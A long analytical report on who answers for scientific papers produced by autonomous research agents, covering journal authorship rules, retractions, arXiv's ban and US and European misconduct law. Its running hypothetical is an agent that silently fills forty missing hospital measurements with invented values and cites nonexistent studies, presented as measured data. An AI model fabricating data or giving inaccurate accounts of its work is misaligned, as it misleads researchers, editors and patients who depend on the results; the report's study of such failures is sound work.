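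Schuklenk, responding to the same debate in *Content, not provenance is what matters*, argues that editors should judge the work and stop policing authorship. This argument is attractive for a philosophy paper, for the same reason that Jones's case is persuasive. It works less well for the dosing paper, because the editor can't see the flaw in the text. Knowing that an agent did the analysis and that nobody checked it would greatly help the editor judge how far to trust the result.

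### What the corresponding author takes on

ICMJE, PLOS and Cambridge University Press describe the corresponding author's job in similar terms, though each emphasises different parts of it.

| Stage | ICMJE | PLOS | Cambridge University Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Complete the details of authorship, ethics approval, trial registration and disclosures | Make sure the manuscript follows all policies; give every author the final version and get their agreement to the author list and contributions | No separate duties listed |
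| During review and production | Answer editors' queries promptly | Confirm in writing that all authors consent to any change of authorship; make sure they have all seen the final draft | Handle revisions and proofs; sign the publishing agreement; arrange payment of any fee |
| After publication | Respond to critiques; cooperate with requests for data or further information | Remain the point of contact; tell co-authors about any problem and see that it is dealt with promptly | Answer queries from all sources for the co-authors, including on ethics and the availability of data |

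Most of the corresponding author's work before publication is administrative. A well-organised person who had never seen the data could do nearly all of it, and ICMJE allows them to delegate the paperwork to co-authors. After publication, the job is much harder without knowing the study. Suppose a pharmacologist writes to ask how the dosing study handled missing measurements. The researcher can reply promptly, as the rules require, but can't give a true answer without finding out what the agent did.

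Under ICMJE's rules, every author is responsible for a paper's accuracy, so the colleague is as responsible for it as the researcher. The corresponding author mainly serves as a contact for readers and editors. PLOS states that this author "takes responsibility for and speaks on behalf of all authors", but the specific duties it lists concern policies, consent and communication. ICMJE recommends that editors copy all listed authors into correspondence, and PLOS emails each of them about the submission. At a journal that did this, the colleague would have had at least one chance to ask about the paper they had put their name to.

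The corresponding author also usually tells the journal who did what. PLOS requires this description to use CRediT, a standard list of fourteen contributor roles that includes formal analysis and validation. In the dosing case, no human could honestly claim either role. Palgrave's *Editorial Policies* offer a sample statement that all authors "read and approved the final manuscript", which would be false for both authors here. Honest answers on these forms would have alerted the editor to a problem, but the editor relies on the researcher to give them.

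A guarantor is a named author who accepts responsibility for the whole paper. Some medical journals ask authors to name one, though ICMJE's authorship criteria don't require it. The guarantor is often also the corresponding author, but a junior researcher can handle the correspondence for a study that a senior colleague guarantees. Kiermer and colleagues recommend that every team identify at least one member as responsible for the quality and integrity of the published work. An agent's paper needs a guarantor more than most, because no co-author can answer for the analysis as their own work. Naming a guarantor would have required the researcher to accept responsibility explicitly for the whole dosing paper, which might have prompted them to read it.

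### Answering for everything, or for a part

Publishers disagree about how much of a paper each author is responsible for. The Association for Computing Machinery makes every author responsible for all of it, and *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its definition of authorship gives them equal responsibility. ICMJE's wording, "accountable for all aspects of the work", also suggests responsibility for the whole paper, although Helgesson and Bülow think it demands less. PLOS holds authors personally accountable for their own contributions and requires them to ensure that somebody investigates and resolves questions about any other part.

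Kiermer and colleagues favour something close to the PLOS rule. They think it is often unrealistic to expect everyone in a large, multidisciplinary team to answer for all of the work, because some members lack the expertise to judge their colleagues' parts. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* similarly calls the ICMJE criteria "not always practical" and prefers the 2018 recommendations by McNutt and colleagues, from which PLOS took its rule.

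For the dosing paper, the researcher and the colleague both answer for the forty values if every author answers for everything, and neither does if each answers only for their own part. The PLOS rule does better than the second model because both of them have to act once somebody raises a question. But it doesn't clearly require anyone to check the values before then, so, like Helgesson and Bülow's reading, it works only if the operator also answers for the agent's part.

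Co-authors can be drawn into a dispute over parts of a paper they didn't work on, as happened in a well-known American case. In 1986 the journal Cell published a paper on immune-system genes in mice by Thereza Imanishi-Kari, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and several co-authors, including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. According to MIT News' *Imanishi-Kari case ends, but debate on scientific conduct continues*, Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, concluded that 17 pages of a laboratory notebook didn't match the published data. Inquiries at MIT and Tufts University found minor errors but no misconduct, and a National Institutes of Health panel also cleared Imanishi-Kari. A congressional committee considered these inquiries inadequate and had the Secret Service examine the notebooks.

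In October 1994 the federal Office of Research Integrity charged Imanishi-Kari with deliberately fabricating and falsifying data. It also recommended barring her from federal research money for ten years, according to HHS's *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996). She appealed and won on all 19 counts. In *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582 (1996)*, the HHS Departmental Appeals Board panel concluded on 21 June that the office had not proved its charges by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely true than false. The panel reached this decision largely because it rejected the Secret Service's testimony, as the Office of Research Integrity acknowledged in its *ORI Newsletter* (1996).

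Nobody accused Baltimore of wrongdoing. He defended Imanishi-Kari throughout, and resigned under pressure as president of Rockefeller University during the furor. Critics in effect held him answerable for a colleague's data, regardless of his own part in the paper. This is some reason not to make every author answer for everything, because people who did nothing wrong can suffer for it. Imanishi-Kari lost her rank at Tufts two years before the panel cleared her. The Office of Research Integrity published a survey of 54 scientists whose cases had ended without a finding of misconduct, and 17 per cent reported severe consequences such as losing a position or a promotion.

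The affair also shows why it helps to have somebody who remembers doing the work. The panel found that the forensic evidence was in some ways consistent with Imanishi-Kari's account of how she kept her notebooks, and that other evidence also supported it. If someone challenged the forty values, the researcher would have no such account to give. The colleague could defend the researcher's honesty, as Baltimore defended Imanishi-Kari's, but that would not show where the numbers came from.

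### What ICMJE added in January 2026

ICMJE (2026) added two sections in its January update that are directly relevant to this case, one on AI in publishing and one on authors' access to data.

The guidance on AI partly restates older duties. Authors should disclose their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper, and describe it in the methods section if AI did the analysis. They should review and edit the output carefully. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* adds that authors should check accuracy and validity before submission "in all use cases". It also says that editors should ask about AI use but remember that authors may not admit to it. A researcher who reads only the abstract of an agent's paper before submitting it has not done what ICMJE asks,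 even if they disclose the agent.

Under ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* section, all authors should be able to review the data supporting the results. If academic authors work with a company or another non-academic partner, at least one academic should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. In sponsored research, the contract should explicitly give the authors access to the data. Editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis.

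This rule may not cover the dosing paper. ICMJE defines a clinical trial as a study that assigns people to an intervention in advance, and the agent only analysed existing records. But the rule's wording isn't limited to trials, so an editor could reasonably apply it. Even then, its general requirement is only an ability to review the data, which is much weaker than requiring a review. The researcher would comply because they had the records and could have looked at them.

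It also matters which data the authors can see. The agent's working dataset has forty plausible numbers where the hospital's records have gaps. A colleague who received only that dataset could study it for a week without noticing anything wrong. The rule for mixed academic and commercial teams is better here because it specifies the primary data, but it doesn't mention code or logs, which an author may need to see how the agent filled the gaps. The most useful part may be that editors can ask which authors participated in the analysis. For the dosing paper, an honest answer would be that none of them did.

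### What checking the dosing paper would take

ICMJE tells authors to check their work but gives no procedure. For this paper, the researcher should start by rerunning the analysis from the original hospital records. If they start from the agent's cleaned dataset, they will get the same recommended dose and see nothing wrong. They should also count the missing values at each step. The hospital's file has forty and the agent's has none, so something filled them in. This count takes a few minutes and requires little knowledge of statistics.

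The researcher next needs to trace each of the forty values to a patient and date in the original records, and then to the line of code or log entry that produced it. Finding the same number somewhere in the files isn't enough, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed how often that happens by chance. A few of the values might have a legitimate source, such as a laboratory report filed separately. The researcher should remove the rest, or impute them openly with a method that allows for the uncertainty, and then rerun the analysis. If the recommended dose changes, the main conclusion was wrong. If it stays the same, the paper needs a corrected dataset and an honest paragraph on missing data.

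The researcher also has to open every reference. A search will show at once that two of them don't exist. The others may exist but not support the sentences that cite them. Hurshman and colleagues mention a 2023 test of medical papers written by ChatGPT in which 47 per cent of references did not exist and another 46 per cent were real but inaccurately cited. Current agents with access to a literature database invent far fewer references, but a program that only confirms that a paper exists won't catch inaccurate citations.

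Finally, somebody should compare the methods section with the code. Lee and colleagues often found discrepancies between the two, so this is a likely place to find unsuspected faults.

Outsiders can do only some of this. PLOS Biology has required authors to share the code behind their results since 1 January 2026, according to its *Code Sharing Guidance*. Its *Code Availability* policy covers code "that you created", which may not include code that an agent wrote. Even with the code, a reader usually couldn't trace the forty values, because patient data are often confidential.

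A researcher without much statistical training can still count the gaps in the data and open the references. They may need a colleague who can judge the imputation and the code, and doing that work could earn the colleague authorship.

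## What do journals and preprint servers do when the paper proves flawed?

Suppose the researcher skips those checks, and soon after publication a pharmacologist tells the journal that two of the dosing paper's references don't exist. The editor can publish a correction to fix an error without withdrawing the paper, an expression of concern to warn readers about serious doubts that the journal hasn't resolved, or a retraction to tell readers to stop relying on the paper. All three notices apply only to the paper, but arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, has also begun to ban authors.

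### Choosing between a correction and a retraction

Many editors look to COPE for advice on these notices. Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), a retraction is meant to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". An editor can retract a paper for unreliable findings without establishing whether they resulted from honest error, naive mistakes or misconduct. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists the criteria for each notice, which would apply to the dosing paper roughly as follows.

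| Notice | Main criteria | When it would fit the dosing paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that doesn't affect the conclusions and has no link to misconduct | If a misprinted reference were the only fault |
| Expression of concern | Significant and credible concerns, but inconclusive evidence or missing data | If nobody could establish where the forty values came from |
| Retraction | Clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, misrepresented or fabricated | If the hospital records showed that the agent had made the values up |

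An editor might accept a correction if the recommended dose stayed the same after a proper reanalysis. But it is hard to call forty invented values a small error, and fabrication is itself a ground for retraction.

Anyone can raise a concern, and COPE's *Dealing with concerns about the integrity of published research* (2023) advises journals to investigate concerns however they arrive. The pharmacologist could write to the editor, post a comment online or publish a critique elsewhere. In July 2026 the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper after an article in another journal, Bioethics, exposed its AI-generated references, according to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026). Authors can also request a retraction.

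The editor makes the final decision, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. The publisher can help investigate and co-sign the notice. The authors can't veto the decision. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* notes that the editor shouldn't delay a retraction because authors or their institutions are slow to respond, or because a university hasn't finished its own investigation.

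A Springer Nature journal followed this pattern in April 2026 when it retracted a meta-analysis on ChatGPT in education. The paper had pooled the results of 51 studies and found substantial benefits for learning. According to GovTech's *Nature Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), the journal retracted it because discrepancies "undermine the confidence the editor can place in the validity of the analysis". The journal accused nobody in that statement. misaligned bits' *Retracted* reports that the authors hadn't replied to the publisher's messages about the retraction, and the journal went ahead without them.

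The US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* project recommends assessing a paper's reliability separately from the question of fault. The editor reviews the paper, the university investigates intent and culpability, and the two share their findings. This separation is particularly useful for an agent's paper. The editor of the dosing paper needs to know whether the forty values match the hospital's records, and can leave the university to decide whether the researcher committed misconduct.

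But the editor doesn't have the hospital's records and has to ask the researcher for them. If the researcher kept no logs and can't share patient data, the evidence may stay inconclusive. COPE allows an expression of concern to be permanent, so a researcher who kept poor records could end up with a milder notice than one who kept good records and handed them over.

COPE's 2025 revision recommends retraction when "there are serious concerns about accountability for the research", or when authors have misrepresented their work, for example by not disclosing that they used AI. COPE was mainly concerned with paper mills, companies that sell fraudulent papers and authorship, but the accountability wording also fits a paper whose authors can't explain how the analysis was done. An editor could probably retract the dosing paper on this ground without finding out where the forty values came from.

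In practice, journals can take months to publish a notice, and often they publish none. COPE wants notices published as soon as the editor is confident that the paper is seriously flawed, but it sets no deadline. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that the notice should follow the decision within a few weeks but can currently take many months. *谁的锅* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a study in The Lancet in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues screened the references of 2.5 million biomedical papers and found at least one fabricated reference in 2,810 of them. When the study came out in May 2026, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of those 2,810 papers.

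Even a prompt retraction doesn't undo what readers have already done based on a paper. The ChatGPT meta-analysis went unretracted for almost a year, and flyingpenguin's *Integrity Breach* counts 504 citations to it, 262 of them in Springer Nature's own journals. The papers that cited it remain unchanged. The hospital that changed its dose would probably have to find the retraction notice on its own.

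### Who bore the consequences in three retractions

PNAS, a leading American journal, published a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain in September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026. The two authors, from Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, had a list of PubMed IDs, which identify papers in a large medical index. They asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the IDs into formatted references and didn't check the result. Most of the dozen or so published references couldn't be traced. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which broke a separate PNAS rule against AI-generated images. They presumably compiled the list from real papers, so the untraceable references look more like an unchecked error than an invention on their part. PNAS still retracted the paper, but 李 and 梅 mention no further penalty.

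The second paper, on forty years of falling fertility in Hong Kong, had a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong as first author and a professor there as corresponding author. China Population and Development Studies, a Springer Nature journal, published it and retracted it two months later, on 15 December 2025, because AI had made up some of the references. The professor had requested the retraction. The university said that the professor had stepped down as associate dean of the Faculty of Social Sciences and from research-related posts, and that the student would go through its disciplinary procedure.

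In the third case, a high-school student in Massachusetts was the sole author of a paper on biased algorithms and inequities in health care. The Journal of Medical Ethics published it in September 2025 and retracted it on 28 May 2026. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that the student had used AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and hadn't verified that the references existed. The notice also mentions evidence that somebody had manipulated the peer review, but the publisher declined to explain. The student agreed to the retraction. After Retraction Watch enquired, a different publisher began investigating another of the student's papers.

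The journals imposed much the same consequence in all three cases. Any further consequences depended on who employed the authors. The Hong Kong professor lost senior posts because the university could hold a senior academic to account for a student's paper. The high-school student had no academic employer, and no supervisor or other co-author to share the blame. If the journal retracted the dosing paper, the researcher and the colleague would each lose a publication, and the university would decide whether either lost anything more.

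In each of these papers, people used AI for part of the work, and anyone with a search engine could have found the fault in minutes. None is known to be the work of an autonomous agent. Retractions over an agent's faulty data analysis would be more relevant to the dosing paper, but they would be much harder to identify, because a journal can retract such a paper without learning how the authors produced it.

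### arXiv's one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced its penalty on the social network X in May 2026. FlowingData reproduces the statement. It begins with arXiv's code of conduct, under which each person who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of its contents, regardless of how they were generated. The penalty applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors submitted a language model's output without checking it. Dietterich gave two kinds of example:

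- hallucinated references;
- remarks left over from a chatbot, such as an offer to revise a summary, or a note that the data in a table are illustrative and the authors should replace them with real numbers.

The authors then can't submit to arXiv for a year. After that, arXiv will take their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them, which largely defeats the purpose of a preprint. arXiv's leadership confirmed to Timmer (2026), an editor at Ars Technica, that the penalty is official policy. Timmer calls the sanctions severe for fields that rely heavily on arXiv.

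Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a somewhat milder penalty to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. "In a number of cases", depending on what they did, arXiv will then ask for peer-reviewed work. It typically lifts this restriction after three such papers. Dietterich's statement had applied the requirement to every suspended author and set no end to it.

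A detection program picks out suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers already online. Moderators have to verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and TechSpot reports that authors can appeal before the ban becomes final.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible. Had the researcher posted the dosing paper there, the two nonexistent studies would have been enough to suspend the colleague as well, who never used the agent or read the paper. This is the rule that every author answers for everything, with a penalty attached. It treats the researcher and the colleague alike, although the researcher had far more opportunity to prevent the fault. Co-authors who never consented to being listed are exempt, and Sigurðsson says arXiv would generally refer whoever added them to their institution. Nor would arXiv suspend a collaboration of thousands because one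 member posted a bad paper. It would ask the collaboration to find and discipline that person, whom arXiv might also suspend.

Dietterich defended the ban to Nature by asking what else authors have failed to check if they miss such simple faults. This inference is sensible, because two fake references in the dosing paper are good evidence that nobody read it closely, which is a reason to suspect the numbers too. Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that offers AI peer review, objected that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't justify letting them post it on arXiv. That seems right for arXiv's own collection, but the ban doesn't help readers who find the work on another site.

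Enforcing the ban is a bigger difficulty. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to police it at scale. Submissions have since risen to 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets, Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On 1 October arXiv began to limit how often anyone can submit, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the limit, but moderators clearly can't read each of 42,000 papers carefully.

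### What conferences now ask of authors

In computer science, conferences do much of what journals do in other fields, and they can reject a paper before it is published. The organisers of ACL 2026, a major conference on language processing, found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. An automated system flagged the suspect citations, human experts confirmed that the works didn't exist, and the organisers rejected the papers. They applied the same rule whether a person or a language model had written the reference. This rule is simpler and less open to dispute than arXiv's, which requires proof that authors failed to check AI output.

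STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to find out whether authors understand what they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* starts from the worry that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their own paper. For its 2027 conference, STOC therefore introduced several rules as experiments:

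- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, partly because they "should be willing to stand behind their work".
- The organisers post every submission publicly, which should discourage unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality.
- At least one author has to explain the paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers can all use language models, but should disclose how.

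The video is the most unusual requirement. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. A listed author has to appear on screen and give the talk themselves, though AI can help with the slides. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

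An operator who read only the abstract would struggle to fill 20 minutes, so the rule makes it harder to submit a paper that nobody has studied. But only one author has to appear, so a colleague who signed without reading could stay off camera. Viewers also can't question a recording, and a diligent operator could learn a script that the agent wrote. The rule would probably still be worth adopting elsewhere, since learning a script requires much more contact with the paper than pressing a submit button.

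The cap did little to keep the total down. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its website lists 1,665. CVPR, a much larger conference on computer vision, allows 25 papers per author. Under CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines*, an author may also submit at most one paper on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer. Qualifying generally requires having published at a recognised venue. This makes it difficult for newcomers to submit papers in bulk, whether they or agents wrote them.

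### A wrong analysis in fluent prose

Most of these measures work best against faults visible in the text. A program can look up every reference and search for leftover chatbot remarks, and a moderator can confirm the result without knowing the field. ACL's organisers could do this for a whole conference in their final checks before publishing. The forty values in the dosing paper look like any other measurements, so the same programs would not flag them.

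If the researcher had used an agent with a better literature search, both fake references would be gone, but the forty values would still be there. The paper would pass a reference check, and arXiv would have no incontrovertible evidence, even though the researcher had checked no more than before. A fake reference suggests that nobody checked the paper, as Dietterich infers, but we can't infer from accurate references that somebody did.

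This version of the paper is becoming more likely, as ScientistTwo's clean reference lists suggest. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI tools that retrieve real papers and found that they almost never invent citations. Their remaining errors are subtler, such as citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. Sigurðsson acknowledges that arXiv's detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI systems evolve and users adapt to whatever arXiv does.

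COPE's procedure can deal with a wrong analysis, as the ChatGPT meta-analysis shows, but only after somebody has noticed it. Readers can check a meta-analysis against the published studies, but they would need confidential patient records to check the dosing paper. Somebody at the hospital that supplied those records could find the forty gaps quickly, but would have no particular reason to look.

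## When does an agent's error count as a person's research misconduct?

If somebody at the hospital finds the forty gaps and tells the university, the journal can retract the paper without settling whose fault it was, but the university may have to decide whether the researcher committed research misconduct. In the United States, the rules depend on who funded the study. If it was the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or another part of the Public Health Service, the university must follow a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93. The Department of Health and Human Services revised it in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and universities must use the new version for allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. Assume for now that NIH funded the dosing study.

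### The federal test

The university can find that the researcher committed misconduct only if all of these are true:

1. The case involves fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research, or in reporting results.
2. The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
3. The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
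4. A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation.

Honest errors and differences of opinion don't count as misconduct.

Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. The forty values fit this definition, because the agent made them up and the paper reports them as measurements. A researcher can be at fault for passing on fabricated data that came from elsewhere, because a person can be reckless in reporting results. Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard, in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, quote a 2018 ruling, *Kreipke*, under which a lead investigator or author can be liable for recklessly permitting false material. That ruling predates research agents, but its reasoning doesn't seem to depend on who or what produced the material.

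HHS defines plagiarism as taking "another person's" ideas, processes, results or words without credit. An agent isn't a person, so passing off its prose as one's own is probably not plagiarism under Part 93, unless the agent copied a human author. The regulation also excludes disputes over authorship and credit, as the consulting firm Ankura points out in *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*. The colleague who signed without reading has broken ICMJE's authorship rules, but unearned authorship alone isn't federal misconduct.

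Whether something is a significant departure depends on what a field normally does. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Embracing AI with integrity* warns that accepted practices for AI will take time to establish. This hardly matters for the forty values, since no field accepts guesses presented as measurements. It would matter more if the university accused the researcher only of checking the agent's work too lightly, because researchers haven't yet agreed on how much checking is enough.

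### Why carelessness is not recklessness

The 2005 version of Part 93 did not define "recklessly". The draft that HHS published in October 2023 defined it as acting "without proper caution" despite a known risk of harm. Commenters asked what "harm" meant, and several wanted examples to help them distinguish careless from reckless supervision. In the final version, people are reckless if they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

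HHS said the new wording would be easier to apply because it refers to research activities and to a specific kind of risk, but it didn't separately explain why it had dropped "without proper caution". That old phrase was close to a test of negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The new test, indifference to a known risk, depends on what the person actually knew and how they responded.

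The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service funds. Its *State of Mind* (2026) tells universities assessing recklessness to look for evidence that the person proposed, performed, reviewed or reported research, knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and was indifferent to it. A departure from accepted practice isn't enough. Nor is it enough that the person should have been more careful, unless they knew there was a risk "under the particular circumstances".

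This protects many senior authors. A professor who never opens a postdoc's data files may be negligent, but isn't reckless without some reason to suspect a problem. A finding of recklessness would be much easier to support if a student warned the professor that the numbers looked wrong and the professor submitted the paper anyway. ORI's guidance gives no worked example of supervision, although commenters asked for one.

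Resnik and colleagues recommend treating an agent like a graduate student. By that analogy, an operator who failed to supervise an agent would usually be no worse than careless. But several agents now have published failure rates, which new students don't. An operator who knows that most of the papers in Lee and colleagues' audit failed an integrity check can't easily claim to have trusted the agent the way a professor trusts a postdoc.

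### The dosing paper with two different operators

A researcher who submits an agent's paper after reading only the abstract may know that the agent sometimes invents values to fill gaps in data, or may never have heard of this happening.

| Element | Operator who knew the agent invents values | Operator who didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Yes: the paper reports forty invented values as measurements | Yes, for the same reason |
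| Significant departure | Yes | Yes |
| State of mind | Reckless, if they did nothing about the risk | Careless at most |
| Preponderance of evidence | The university needs proof of what they knew, such as messages or a log they had opened | The university has no knowledge to prove |
| Honest error | Very hard to argue | Arguable, though they did little to prevent it |
| Likely result | Research misconduct | No research misconduct |

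The paper, the patients and the amount of checking are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on whether the researcher knew of the risk. This is perverse, because a researcher who takes a course on agents' faults and then fails to check an agent's work is worse off than one who skipped the course. The knowledgeable researcher can still avoid a finding of misconduct by checking, because someone who seriously tries to find invented values isn't indifferent to the risk. ORI doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

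A researcher who knew that these particular forty values were guesses would be worse off than either operator. If the researcher had read a log entry describing how the agent filled the gaps, and still let the paper call the values measurements, the university could find that they acted knowingly. It would have to choose between that finding and recklessness, since under ORI's guidance a university that finds recklessness can't also find that the person acted knowingly or intentionally.

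How far ignorance protects a researcher depends on how specifically they must have known the risk. On a broad reading, knowing that language models make things up is enough. Few people using a research agent in late 2026 could deny knowing that, and NIH has warned applicants about it. University of Maine's *NIH Notice* quotes a July 2025 announcement that AI use may result in "plagiarism, fabricated citations, or other kinds of research misconduct". On a narrow reading, the researcher must have known that an agent might invent measurements in a task like this one, and a general warning that mentions citations doesn't establish that. ORI's phrase about "particular circumstances" seems to support the narrow reading, though a committee could infer specific knowledge from the researcher's emails, training or earlier trouble with the same agent.

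In some other areas of US law, courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as equivalent to knowing it. A committee might apply the same idea to a researcher who refused to open the agent's log for fear of what it would contain. This would be a risky basis for a finding, because neither Part 93's definitions nor ORI's guidance on state of mind mentions deliberate avoidance. A university could reduce the problem more simply by warning all its researchers in writing that agents invent data, which would make it much harder for them to claim ignorance.

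### Proving an honest error

An operator who didn't know about an agent's error may still have to defend themselves. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) published guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. According to the University of Arizona's summary in *Generative AI in Research*, a researcher whose AI tool alters research data bears the burden of proving that this was an honest error. ORI's *Honest Error* (2025) recommends that committees consider whether the fault was a single occurrence or part of a pattern, whether an honest mistake is scientifically plausible, and whether the person took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. It also mentions people who readily admit a mistake but don't try to explain how it happened. An operator who kept no logs may be unable to explain how the agent's error happened.

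The researcher could therefore fail to prove an honest error while the university fails to prove recklessness. A committee might treat the failed defence as proof of guilt. *More Than a Box to Check*, an article from the American law firm Cohen Seglias, argues that committees should have to make a specific finding of intent. That seems right, because Part 93 requires the university to prove the person's state of mind. If it can't, there is no misconduct, even if nobody believes the researcher was careful. The forty values would then be an unchecked error, for which Part 93 has no separate category.

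Agents also make the usual evidence of intent less reliable. ORI's signs of deliberate misconduct include manipulated images, falsifications that all support the hypothesis, and falsifications whose number and pattern couldn't have arisen otherwise. These are good signs of fraud when a person prepared the data by hand, but an agent could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it, for example by filling gaps in the data with values that fit the trend it had already found. Spector-Bagdady's *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* (2025) anticipates more unintentional fabrication of this kind and argues that both error and intent will be hard to establish afterwards. It therefore favours standards that researchers have to meet in advance.

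### What ORI's guidance on AI adds

ORI's August guidance mainly explains how universities should apply the existing definitions when somebody has used generative AI. It creates no new offence and does not change the legal test.

It advises universities not to rely on AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The Office of Research Integrity explains that misconduct needs proof beyond a detector's output, and Ankura adds that a committee can treat the output as a lead. For the dosing paper, a detector could at best show that an AI system wrote the prose, which isn't misconduct under Part 93. The committee would still need the hospital's records to prove fabrication.

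Disclosing the use of AI helps a researcher's defence but doesn't guarantee protection, which also depends on what the researcher disclosed. If the dosing paper had named the agent in its methods section but still described the forty values as measurements, readers would have been just as misled. If it had explained that the agent estimated forty missing values, and how, a reader could have objected to the method, but it would be hard to call the values fabricated. The University of Arizona reports that generating or processing data with AI without disclosing it, or while describing it inaccurately, may itself be evidence of fabrication or falsification.

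Under ORI's reading of Part 93, a hallucinated reference may not count as fabrication, because fabrication concerns data or results and a reference usually isn't either. The exception is when the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. The two nonexistent studies in the dosing paper are probably background citations, so they wouldn't count. This reading is defensible, but it means that the easiest fault to prove, which could get both authors suspended from arXiv, may not be federal misconduct.

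The advice that NIH (2026) published with ORI staff in May is broader. The writing-software company Thesify lists its examples of conduct that can raise concerns about integrity:

- presenting AI-generated data as if somebody had collected them;
- altering images with AI without disclosing it;
- presenting nonexistent references as real;
- copying substantial AI-generated text without disclosure;
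- generating an entire paper or grant application with AI.

The dosing paper matches at least three of these. It would match the last even if every number in it were correct.

The May reminder and the August guidance don't strictly contradict each other, because conduct can raise concerns without being misconduct. But a researcher who read only the reminder might reasonably think that any fake reference put them at risk of a federal misconduct finding. Funders' policies help define a research community's accepted practices, so the reminder may also make it easier to show that an undisclosed, fully generated paper departs from them. It wouldn't make a background citation count as data or prove that a researcher knew of a risk. Even without a misconduct finding, NIH's 2025 notice on grant applications allows the agency to withhold future awards, suspend or end a grant, or refuse to cover costs.

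### Misconduct through an AI tool

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most other sciences, has its own misconduct rules. It revised its guide for applicants and grant holders in December 2025. According to Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, NSF's wording now covers misconduct that someone commits through other people, entities or AI-based tools.

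If NSF had funded the dosing study, the researcher could hardly argue that the agent, and not they, had made up the forty values. But the new wording concerns how somebody commits misconduct, and NSF's regulation still requires that the person act recklessly, knowingly or intentionally. The wording alone therefore doesn't cover a researcher who didn't know that the tool was fabricating data.

NSF's older guidance on intent might treat an operator as reckless whatever they knew about agents. *Assessing Intent in RM Investigations* (2021), from NSF's inspector general, describes people as reckless if they handled materials with "a lack of proper caution", were indifferent to the chance that the materials were false, or both. A lack of caution could therefore be enough on its own. An operator who submitted an agent's paper after reading only the abstract surely lacked proper caution.

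The same conduct could therefore count as reckless under an NSF grant but only careless under an NIH grant. The inspector general offers the definition as supplementary guidance, so a university might not follow it. NSF's guidance retains almost the same phrase that HHS dropped from its draft, which may matter more for research agents than the new reference to AI tools.

### Gross negligence in Denmark and Sweden

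The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which the federation of European academies revised in 2023, defines misconduct much as the US rules do: fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. It also lists hiding the use of AI in drafting publications as an unacceptable practice. It sets no detailed test for the researcher's state of mind and leaves investigations largely to universities and national bodies. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) now mention agentic AI, but they are recommendations, so national law matters more in a contested case.

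In Denmark, fabrication, falsification or plagiarism by a researcher is misconduct if it is intentional or grossly negligent and is material to the research. Gross negligence is a serious failure to take care, and it doesn't obviously require knowing of the risk. An operator who submitted a medical paper after reading only the abstract could plausibly be grossly negligent even if they had never heard of an agent inventing data.

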